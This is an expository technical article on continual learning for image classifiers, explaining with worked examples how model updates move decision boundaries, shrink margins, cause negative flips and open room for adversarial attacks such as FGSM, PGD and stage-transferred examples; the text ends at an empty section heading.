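# How model updates in continual learning move decision boundaries and open new adversarial vulnerabilities

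## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and continual learning

Continual learning is the training of one machine-learning model on a sequence of datasets, with little or no access to the earlier ones. Each step in the sequence is a stage, and an update is the change in the model from the end of one stage to the end of the next. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a list of classes. They are trained this way mostly for practical reasons. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) mention robots with too little memory to keep old images, and health services that may not store patients' data for long.

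Every update changes the model's parameters and, with them, its decision boundaries, the places in the space of possible inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. If a boundary moves closer to an image that the model still classifies correctly, a smaller alteration will carry the image across. An image that an attacker deliberately alters in this way is an adversarial example. Neural networks that learn everything in one go have adversarial examples too, so a successful attack on an updated model may exploit a weakness that the update opened or one that the old version already had. The model may also have forgotten the class altogether, in which case it misclassifies even the unaltered image. If the old version classified that image correctly, the error is a negative flip.

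### Logits, boundaries and margins

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The boundary between classes i and j consists of the inputs where their logits are equal and no third class has a higher logit. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest boundary.

For a linear classifier the margin has an exact formula, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on it. Let class i have the logit zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ a constant. Suppose the model puts x in class i, and take any other class j. The lead of i over j is

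zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

Adding a perturbation r to the input changes this lead by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·r, and to reach the boundary the change has to cancel the lead exactly. A perturbation of a given length does the most damage when it points straight against wᵢ − wⱼ. It then lowers the lead by its own length times ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂, the length of the weight difference. The shortest perturbation that brings the two logits level therefore has length

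dᵢⱼ(x) = (zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂,

which is the logit difference divided by the norm of the weight difference. The margin is the smallest such distance over all the other classes j.

If one class leads another by 2 in logits and their weight vectors differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, the boundary between them is 2/5 = 0.4 away from the input. Doubling all the weights and constants doubles the lead to 4 but leaves the distance at 0.4, so a large lead in logits does not guarantee a large margin.

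Only the last layer of a deep network is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in the space of those features. But an attacker changes pixels, and in pixel space the boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates the distance. It replaces the network with its best linear fit at the current point, uses the formula to find the nearest boundary of that fit, steps there, and repeats until the prediction changes. This greedy procedure may miss a shorter route, so its answer is an upper bound on the margin. The margins it found were still small. For GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, the length of the average perturbation was about 0.2% of the length of the image.

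### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a model classifies an input x correctly, an adversarial example for x is a valid input within a distance ε of x that the model puts in a different class. The maximum distance ε is the perturbation budget.

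A budget is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring distance. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once as long as no pixel changes much. For small colour photographs, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and changing them all by the full amount produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, so budgets in the two norms cannot be compared directly. The distance formula also depends on the norm. For L∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weight differences. In the example above, that sum is 7, and a shift of 2/7 (about 0.29) in each coordinate reaches the boundary.

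Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

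Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to a neural network. It computes the gradient of the loss (the training measure of error) with respect to the input, and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct class. One step is enough, which makes the method cheap but crude.

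Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves the input back inside the budget if necessary and recomputes the gradient at the new point. It often starts from a random point within the budget.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and Square Attack queries the model without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail.

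Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is only an upper bound on real robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where that one failed. PGD can fail when a model is extremely confident, because the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero and give the attack no direction to follow. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than ten points. In continual learning, *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 36.83% robust accuracy for one of its models under PGD and 16.71% for the same model under AutoAttack.

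### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the class the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, and their success rates are not comparable with those of untargeted attacks. For instance, *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) counts only inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and allows perturbations of up to 32/255, four times the customary limit.

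Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for one with little or none, who may still be able to submit queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. FGSM and PGD need gradients and therefore access to the model, but an attacker without access can run them on a substitute model and try the resulting examples on the target. These transferred attacks work, though usually less well than direct ones. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, examples made against one network caused a second network to err 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a direct attack on that kind of network.

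In continual learning, an earlier version of the model is an unusually good substitute for the current one. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) defines a stage-transferred attack as one that uses the model from an earlier stage to make adversarial examples against the model from a later stage. An attacker who kept a copy of last year's release could mount this attack without obtaining this year's.

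In all of these attacks, the attacker alters only the inputs at test time. Poisoning is a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

### Learning in stages

Catastrophic forgetting, the oldest problem of continual learning, occurs because training on new data moves the parameters away from the values that suited the old data. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out most of what simple networks had learned. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues had expected in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because many small parameter changes might largely cancel out. Many companies still avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on all their data.

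The difficulty of the problem depends on what the model has to decide at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. Suppose a model first learns cats and dogs, and later cows and horses.

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the stage along with the image. It only ever has to tell cats from dogs, or cows from horses.
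- In class-incremental learning it receives the image alone and must choose among all four animals.
- In domain-incremental learning the classes stay the same and the circumstances change, as when a model learns to recognise objects indoors and then outdoors.

The standard tests divide two existing collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs into stages. Split-CIFAR10 has ten classes in five stages of two, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. Split-CIFAR100 has 100 classes, usually in ten stages of ten, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Some studies divide the classes differently. For example, Bai and colleagues used five stages of twenty.

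In the class-incremental version of Split-CIFAR100, the 100 classes form 4,950 pairs, and each pair can share a decision boundary. Only 450 of these pairs lie within a single stage. For the other 4,500, the model has to separate two classes without ever having both full training sets at the same time.

Researchers have three main remedies for forgetting. Replay keeps a small store of old examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training. Distillation trains the new version to reproduce the old version's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, often just the images of the current stage. Penalties on weight change add a term to the loss,

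½ Σₖ Ωₖ (θₖ − θₖ,old)²,

where θₖ,old is the value of parameter k after the previous stage and Ωₖ is an estimate of how much the earlier stages depend on it. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

The first two act on what the model outputs, the third on its parameters, and van de Ven and colleagues found that the difference matters a great deal once the model has to choose among all classes. Their figures for Split-CIFAR100, in per cent of unaltered test images classified correctly after the last stage, are these:

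| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Penalty on weight change (EWC) | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Distillation on current images | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| All data at once | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

EWC comes close to the ceiling in the task-incremental column but is almost useless in the class-incremental one. A model that recognised only the ten newest classes could score at most 10% there, and models without stored examples do favour the newest classes, a tendency that Masana and colleagues call task-recency bias. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that penalties fail because they preserve old distinctions without comparing old classes with new ones. Replay allows that comparison, but van de Ven and colleagues used a large buffer. By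 the last stage, its 100 images per class amounted to a fifth of the training set, whereas Bai and colleagues kept 2,000 images in all.

### Adversarial training

None of these remedies aims at robustness. The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a problem with two nested parts:

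min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which finds, for each training example, the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum for every batch of images, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, trained a standard network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 91.81% of unaltered test images and 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training, it correctly classified 79.33% of unaltered images and 50.93% under the same attack.

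Mi and colleagues adapted the method to continual learning by changing only the data in the formula, averaging over the current stage's examples and the replay buffer together. New classes then contribute thousands of images to attack and defend, while all the old classes together contribute at most 200 in the smallest version of their Split-CIFAR10 experiment.

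## How training on new data moves the boundaries between classes

Training on new classes moves the boundaries of the old ones in several ways. The model can now assign to a new class inputs that it used to assign to an old one. Training on the new images also lowers the old classes' logits and changes the layers that compute the features of every image. Replay, distillation and weight penalties limit these changes, but only for the particular images or weights they apply to.

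### New classes compete with old ones

Suppose a linear classifier has no bias terms and two classes, A with weights (1, 0) and B with weights (−1, 0). For the input (1, 0), the logit of A is 1 and the logit of B is −1. The margin is the logit difference, 2, divided by the length of the weight difference (2, 0), which is also 2, so the margin is 1.

An update now adds a class C with the weights (0, 1) and leaves A and B unchanged. C's logit for the input is 0, so the prediction is still A. However, A leads C by 1 and the weight difference (1, −1) has length √2, so the boundary with C is only 0.71 away. Suppose further training doubles C's weights to (0, 2). C's logit for the input is still 0, so A still leads by 1, but the weight difference now has length √5 and the margin falls to 0.45.

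An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can now succeed. The best perturbation runs straight towards the boundary with C and moves the input from (1, 0) to about (0.78, 0.45). The same perturbation has no effect on the earlier versions:

| Version | Prediction for (1, 0) | Margin of (1, 0) | Logits of A, B and C after the perturbation | Prediction after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | A | 1 | 0.78, −0.78, none | A |
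| C = (0, 1) added | A | 0.71 | 0.78, −0.78, 0.45 | A |
| C doubled to (0, 2) | A | 0.45 | 0.78, −0.78, 0.89 | C |

All three versions give the unaltered input the same logits for A and B and the same prediction, so a test on unaltered inputs would miss the change.

As long as the old weights stay frozen, adding classes can shrink an old class's region but never grow it, because the old class keeps an input only if its logit also exceeds those of all the new classes. For the same reason, the margin of an input that the model still classifies correctly can fall but never rise. Which old class loses inputs depends on where the new class has high logits. If C had the weights (−2, 0) instead, the margin of (1, 0) would still be 1, but C's logit would exceed B's at every input previously assigned to B, so B would lose its whole region even though its weights had not changed.

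When a training stage uses only new images, nothing keeps the new classes' logits low on old images. *CIFNet* (2025) describes this problem in a classifier that never modifies the output neurons of earlier classes. The neurons for the new classes have not been trained on old classes and may respond strongly to them, which biases the predictions. *CIFNet* distinguishes this bias from catastrophic forgetting, because the old neurons keep everything they learned. It corrects the bias by calibrating the new neurons against examples of the old classes.

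### Cross-entropy lowers the logits of old classes

In most methods the old weights do change, and the usual loss function pushes them in a predictable direction. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the cross-entropy loss for an example of class y is the negative logarithm of the probability of y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

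The derivative of the last term with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ again. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. Therefore

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ for every wrong class k, and ∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1 for the correct class.

On each training example, gradient descent lowers the logit of every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability, and raises the logit of the correct class by the sum of those decreases. Training on an image from a new class therefore lowers the logits of all the old classes.

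Training on an image changes the logits by changing the class weights. If h(x) is the feature vector of image x and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, the gradient for the weight vector wₖ is (pₖ − 1)·h(x) for the correct class and pₖ·h(x) for the others. If the features stay fixed, a training step of size η on a new image x therefore changes the logit of an old class k on an old image x′ by −η·pₖ·h(x)·h(x′). *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (Liang, Chen et al., 2023) points out that the features of common image networks are never negative, because the layer before them replaces negative values with zero. In these networks, the step can therefore lower the old class's logit on x′ but not raise it, and the drop is larger when the two images share more features.

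The boundary moves even without shared features. Suppose that C in the example above has weights (0, 1), and the model takes one training step of size 1 on a new image of class C with features (0, 1). The image's logits are 0, 0 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.21 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.58 for C. The step changes A's weights from (1, 0) to (1, −0.21) and C's from (0, 1) to (0, 1.42). The logits of the old input (1, 0) do not change, but its margin falls from 0.71 to 0.52. If each class also has a trainable constant, starting at zero, A's constant falls by 0.21 and C's rises by 0.42. A's lead over C then shrinks to 0.36, and the margin to 0.19.

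Replayed images of the old classes push in the opposite direction, but there are few of them. Summed over the training examples, the gradient for the constant of class k is the sum of the predicted probabilities pₖ minus the number of examples of class k. It reaches zero only when the average predicted probability of the class equals its share of the examples. Without replay, an old class has a share of zero, so its constant is pushed down, ever more weakly, as long as the class has any probability left. With replay, the share is still low. If half of every batch is new and half comes from the buffer, then in the last of ten stages on Split-CIFAR100, ten new classes divide one half and ninety old classes divide the other, so each new class supplies nine times as many examples as each old one. Adversarial training strengthens the downward push because its perturbed inputs raise the probabilities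 of wrong classes.

### Task-recency bias and its corrections

The result is task-recency bias. In a model trained on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, Masana and colleagues found longer weight vectors and higher constants for the most recent classes. Liang and colleagues replayed from a buffer of 5,000 images and measured higher average weights and logits for new classes than for old ones, and the gap widened from stage to stage.

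The bias toward new classes can occur even when their weight vectors are not longer. In *DLER*, Lin, Feng and Lee (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in two stages of 50 classes, also with 5,000 stored images. With ordinary replay, the old classes had longer weight vectors than the new ones (2.08 on average against 1.86) but lower constants (−0.22 against 0.22). The network classified only 17.7% of old-class images correctly, compared with 36.9% for new classes. When the researchers removed the lengths and constants at test time and compared only the angles between features and weights, accuracy on the old classes fell to 12.7%. Much of the bias must therefore have been in the directions of the weight vectors, which the training step in the example also turned.

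Some corrections change the loss. Masana and colleagues found that without stored images, a softmax over only the current stage's classes causes much less forgetting than a softmax over all classes, because new images no longer push the old logits down. For training with replay, *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a separated softmax, which compares old examples only with old classes and new examples only with new classes. But neither loss compares old classes with new ones, so training never sets the boundary between them.

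Other corrections adjust the classifier after the main training. BiC, which Masana and colleagues survey, multiplies the logits of the newest classes by one number and adds another, both fitted on held-out images. EEIL ends each stage with a short round of training on the same number of images from each class. iCaRL ignores the final layer at test time and chooses the class whose stored images have average features nearest to those of the test image. In *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025) give each stage its own part of the network. Stages trained in isolation produce outputs on different scales, so the method rescales each stage's final-layer weights and constants by a high but typical output value.

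Correcting the logits moves boundaries as well as changing predictions. Adding an amount b to the logit of a new class j shifts its boundary with an old class i by b/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ towards the old class. Subtracting b shifts the boundary the same distance towards the new class, which increases the old class's margin and reduces the new class's. In the version of the example where C has the weights (0, 2), subtracting 0.5 from C's logit raises the margin of the old input (1, 0) from 0.45 to 0.67, but lowers the margin of a new input at (0, 1), which belongs to C, from 0.89 to 0.67. The correction cannot repair a boundary between two old classes because it does not change their logits.

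LUCIR replaces the logits with the cosine of the angle between features and weights, multiplied by a common scale, so that neither the lengths nor the constants matter. As Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests, this leaves any bias in the directions. They proposed using cosines to learn the new images and ordinary logits to replay the old ones:

| Learning, replay and testing | Old classes correct (%) | New classes correct (%) | All classes correct (%) |
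|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits throughout | 17.7 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Cosines throughout | 14.9 | 38.9 | 26.9 |
| Cosines for new images, ordinary logits for replay and testing | 30.9 | 28.1 | 29.5 |

The mixture reversed the bias, but total accuracy rose by only about two points because losses on the new classes offset most of the gain on the old ones.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) gives a case in which the directions of the classifier's weights fail completely. Some methods replay synthetic images because they cannot store photographs. The classifier then sees real photographs of the new class and synthetic pictures of the old one, so the classes differ in both content and origin. If the new class has features s + d, where s represents its content and d represents being real, and the replayed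 old class has features −s − d, then a real photograph of the old class has features d − s. Its dot product with the new class's direction is proportional to ‖d‖² − ‖s‖². When the difference in origin is larger than the difference in content, this product is positive, and the classifier assigns real photographs of the old class to the new one even if its weights have equal lengths.

### Shared features drift

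So far the features have stayed fixed, but training usually changes the earlier layers too. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features of a new image is

∂L/∂h = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y.

Training moves the features of new images towards the weights of their own class and away from the probability-weighted average of all classes' weights. This changes layers that old images also pass through, so their features move too, even though no old images were used to compute the update. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) compares this drift under cross-entropy with the drift under a squared-error loss. Cross-entropy may cause less drift if the classes are far enough apart, because its gradient shrinks once the model is confident about the new images.

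If the features of an old image change by Δ, its distance to the boundary between classes i and j in feature space changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·Δ / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂. Only the part of Δ perpendicular to the boundary affects this distance. In the example with C = (0, 2), a drift from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2) halves A's lead over C to 0.5 and reduces the distance from 0.45 to 0.22. A drift from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.1) is parallel to the boundary and leaves the distance unchanged.

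For an attacker who alters pixels, the sensitivity of the features matters as well as their position. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Near an image, DeepFool's linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖Jᵀ(wᵢ − wⱼ)‖₂.

An update could double every entry of J without changing an image's features or logits. By this estimate, the margin would halve, but the old and new versions of the model would differ only on altered copies of the image.

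Freezing the feature extractor prevents the drift. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, explain why many methods without stored images do this. Such methods summarise each old class by the mean and spread of its features, and the summary remains valid only if the extractor is frozen or barely changes. If the extractor does change, the learner has to estimate the drift without the old images. But a frozen extractor limits later classes to the features it learned for the first stage. The paper's method trains additional extractors for later stages, freezes each one, and joins their outputs. Even with frozen extractors, the classifier can still assign an old class's inputs to a new class.

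### What the remedies hold in place

Replay corrects the logits at the stored images. How far the correction extends to other images of the same class depends on their features. Lin and colleagues derived a bound for an old class p and a competing class c. Let m(h) be the logit lead of p over c divided by the length of the feature vector h. If r is a replayed image's feature vector and u another's, and the two classes have equal constants, then

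m(u) ≥ m(r) − ‖w_p − w_c‖₂ · √(2[1 − cos(u, r)]).

A positive lead at the stored image thus protects other images whose features point in nearly the same direction. In the example, suppose the replay buffer contains the input (1, 0). With C's weights at (0, 1), the bound guarantees that A beats C for all feature vectors within about 41 degrees of the stored one. When C's weights double, A's lead at the stored image is unchanged, but the guarantee shrinks to about 26 degrees. The actual boundary is slightly farther out, at 45 degrees before the doubling and about 27 degrees after.

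The bound applies to features, but a small change to an image's pixels may rotate its feature vector by a large angle. Replay trains on an image and perhaps a few standard variations, such as crops and reflections, while an attacker may choose any point within the perturbation budget.

A small buffer also distorts the training signal. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) identifies three sources of interference in the last layer for each old class. The class's stored images give a different gradient than its full training set would, the stored images of the other old classes have the same problem, and the new images add their own gradient. These effects vary by class, so the same buffer may protect some old classes much better than others.

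In the form of distillation that Masana and colleagues describe, the loss compares the old and new versions' softmax probabilities over the old classes only. Adding the same amount to all the old logits leaves these probabilities unchanged. If training lowers every old logit by 5, the distillation loss stays the same, but all the boundaries between old and new classes move. The model can keep the same relative probabilities for cat and dog while both become less probable relative to cow, a newly learned class.

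Methods that match raw logits can prevent such a shift. DER++, for example, stores the model's logits with each replayed image and later penalises the squared difference between the stored and current logits. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits this penalty, for a group of n classes, into two parts. The first is n times the squared change in the group's average logit, and it fixes the group's overall level. The second is the sum of the squared changes in each logit's deviation from that average, and it fixes the pattern within the group.

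They tested which part matters on Split-CIFAR100 in ten stages, with 500 stored images. The network had an output for all 100 classes from the start, so each stored record included logits for classes the model had yet to learn. Final accuracy fell from 37.6% to 22.5% when the network was not trained to match these later classes' stored logits. The exact values mattered little, since replacing all of them with the constant −2 or −4 changed accuracy by less than half a point. The benefit came from keeping the later classes' logits low, and at similar levels, on old images.

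In separate runs, Deng and colleagues added a single number to all the logits of the last stage's classes, chosen so that their average predicted probability matched their true share. Dropping the later-class matching lowered accuracy by 14.9 points without this correction but by only 1.8 points with it, so most of the loss came from recency bias, a shift common to all of those logits. When the researchers swapped stored logits among the wrong classes that the model already knew, accuracy fell by 4.3 points before the correction and by 4.0 after it, so correcting the shared shift does not restore the relations between individual classes. Neither test measured how far the images were from the decision boundaries.

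Weight penalties affect the boundary less directly, and the weights of a new class have no earlier role for them to protect. In the first example, A and B never changed, which is the best any penalty could achieve, but the margin still fell by more than half.

### Sequential training as projection

For linear classifiers, there is an exact account of where each update goes. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, study a model with a single weight vector w, which predicts the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each stage supplies new examples (x, y), where y is the correct label. Training minimises an exponential loss plus a penalty on the distance from the previous weights:

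Σ exp(−y w·x) + (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖².

The theory considers a very weak penalty, with λ approaching zero. The weights then grow without limit, but predictions depend only on their direction. Evron and colleagues proved that, for almost all datasets that a linear classifier can separate, this direction approaches that of the solution to a simpler problem:

wₜ = the vector w closest to wₜ₋₁ for which y w·x ≥ 1 for every example of stage t.

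The constraints of each training stage define a convex region in the space of weights. Each update projects the old weights onto the new stage's region, so it moves them only as far as the new examples require. The update does not include the constraints of earlier stages, so the new weights may violate them.

Two stages with one example each show the effect on the margin. The first stage contains the example (1, 0) with the label +1. Projecting from zero gives w = (1, 0), which puts the example at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The second stage contains (−0.6, 0.8), also with the label +1. Its score w·x is −0.6 under the current weights, but the constraint requires 1, so the projection adds 1.6 times the example and w becomes (0.04, 1.28). The new weights still classify the first example correctly, with a score of 0.04, but its distance to the boundary has fallen from 1 to 0.03. Training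 on both examples together would have given w = (1, 2) and a distance of 0.45 for each.

The theory's measure of forgetting, which is the largest value of (max{0, 1 − y w·x})² among the examples of an earlier stage, detects this kind of damage. Here it rises from 0 to 0.92, but a prediction can be wrong only at a value of 1 or more, so those examples are all still classified correctly.

If all the stages have a common solution, no update increases the distance between the current weights and the set of common solutions, but the updates may not bring the weights close to that set. Evron and colleagues constructed a sequence of single-example stages, each only slightly different from the last, in which the learner remains far from any common solution even as the number of stages grows without limit.

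If the stages recur in a cycle or at random, the weights converge to a solution common to all stages, whose smallest margin is at least half the best possible. In the two-example case, one more pass through both stages raises the first example's distance to the boundary from 0.03 to 0.35. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, object that real training stops after a fixed number of steps rather than running to convergence with a vanishing penalty. For plain gradient descent with such a limit and recurring stages, they obtained the stronger result that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest possible margin over all the data. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) also covers stages that arrive in random order without repetition. In the weak-penalty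 setting, it bounds forgetting after T updates by a multiple of 1/√T.

Linear theory also reveals a flaw in weight penalties such as EWC, which bases its importance weights on Fisher information. Evron and colleagues proved that weighting by the full Fisher matrix prevents all forgetting in linear regression, where the model predicts a number, if one set of model weights can fit every stage. This guarantee does not hold for classification. In their counterexample, the first stage has two perpendicular examples in two dimensions, so the Fisher matrix gives equal importance to all directions and the weighted penalty is no better than an unweighted one.

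This theory does not cover much of what happens in a deep class-incremental model. Every stage uses the same two labels, so no new class competes with the old ones, and the setting is closer to domain-incremental learning. The features are also fixed, so they cannot drift. Evron and colleagues leave extensions to future work, including cross-entropy with many classes, data that no linear classifier can separate, and penalties of ordinary strength.

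*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from linear models to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number, as in a network with ReLU layers and no bias terms. Updates with a vanishing penalty are still projections, but the regions are no longer convex. The nearest point may therefore not be unique, and a tiny change in the old weights may produce very different new ones.

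Convergence can also fail. Schliserman and colleagues constructed a case with four parameters and two training stages, each with one example. A common solution exists, but it needs a nonzero value for a parameter that starts at zero and that no projection ever changes, so the model always gets one of the two examples wrong, however often the stages alternate. They could guarantee convergence only for models that start close enough to a common solution, which they consider plausible when a large pretrained model is fine-tuned. The guaranteed rate of convergence also tends to worsen as networks get deeper. Their classifiers, too, have only two labels, so their analysis doesn't cover the arrival of new classes.

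## What an update can do to a single input

Accuracy can stay the same across an update while many individual predictions change. Researchers find these changes by comparing the old and new versions' outputs on the same test input. In a negative flip, the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Sometimes both versions are right, but a decision boundary has moved closer to the input and shortened its margin. In a robustness negative flip, no attack within the budget succeeded on the input before the update, but at least one does afterward.

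### Negative and positive flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, formalised flips as a way to judge software updates. For N test inputs xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ, the negative flip rate (NFR) and the positive flip rate (PFR) are

NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

PFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[old(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and new(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where old(x) and new(x) are the two versions' predictions and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

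Predictions can flip even when the classes and training data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that had the same design and the same training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. Because their accuracy was equal, half of these differences would be negative flips if one network replaced the other, a rate of about 5.2%. Estimates of how many negative flips an update causes should allow for this background rate.

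A version that makes more errors also has more opportunities for negative flips. To correct for this, Yan and colleagues divide the rate by the value it would have if the two versions made their errors independently:

relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − E_old) · E_new],

where E_old and E_new are the two error rates. In one test, the old network knew 500 ImageNet classes and the new one all 1,000. On images of the original 500 classes, the error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65%, with a negative flip rate of 8.05%. Independent errors would have produced about 19%, so the relative rate was about 42%. When they trained a small network twice on the same 1,000 classes, the relative rate was 30%. Adding classes therefore seems to cause extra flips, but many would probably have occurred anyway. Starting from the old version's weights did not eliminate negative flips either.

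### Forgetting is the difference between the two rates

The new version is right on every input that the old one got right, except the negative flips, and also on the positive flips. If A_old and A_new are the accuracies on the same test set, then

A_new = A_old − NFR + PFR.

Forgetting, F, is the fall in accuracy, so

F = A_old − A_new = NFR − PFR.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the identity with ten inputs and two possible updates. Both updates cause the same amount of forgetting, but one produces a single negative flip and the other produces three. For the totals to match, the update with three negative flips must also correct two more of the old version's errors than the other does, but those corrections don't help a user who relied on the three lost answers.

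The identity also recovers positive flip rates that a study did not publish. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, doubled the number of classes and reported the old classes' error rates and negative flips. Subtracting the forgetting from the negative flip rate gives the last column here (all figures are percentages of old-class test images):

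| Update | Old-class error, before and after | Forgetting | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 to 100 classes, same network design | 33.27, 40.40 | 7.13 | 14.04 | 6.91 |
| ImageNet, 500 to 1,000 classes, same network design | 25.55, 28.40 | 2.85 | 9.15 | 6.30 |
| ImageNet, 500 to 1,000 classes, larger new network | 25.55, 22.32 | −3.23 | 6.14 | 9.37 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained network, only the last layer trained | 13.28, 19.44 | 6.16 | 7.08 | 0.92 |

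With the larger ImageNet network, accuracy on the old classes improved, yet about one old-class image in sixteen went from right to wrong. In the test that trained only the last layer, nearly all the flips were from right to wrong. This is expected if the features hardly change and the update mainly causes the network to assign some old-class images to new classes.

In the first three updates, Ricci and colleagues trained the new network from scratch on all the old and new classes, so a lack of old training data cannot explain those flips. In continual learning, most of the old data is missing, which adds another cause.

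The identity describes a single update, but continual-learning studies usually measure forgetting from the best accuracy any earlier version reached, which may not be the previous version's. If accuracy on an old stage goes from 90% to 80% and then to 85%, the second update's positive flip rate is five points higher than its negative flip rate, but forgetting by the usual measure is still five points. The identity holds for that measure only when the previous version had the best accuracy so far.

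### A shorter margin with the same prediction

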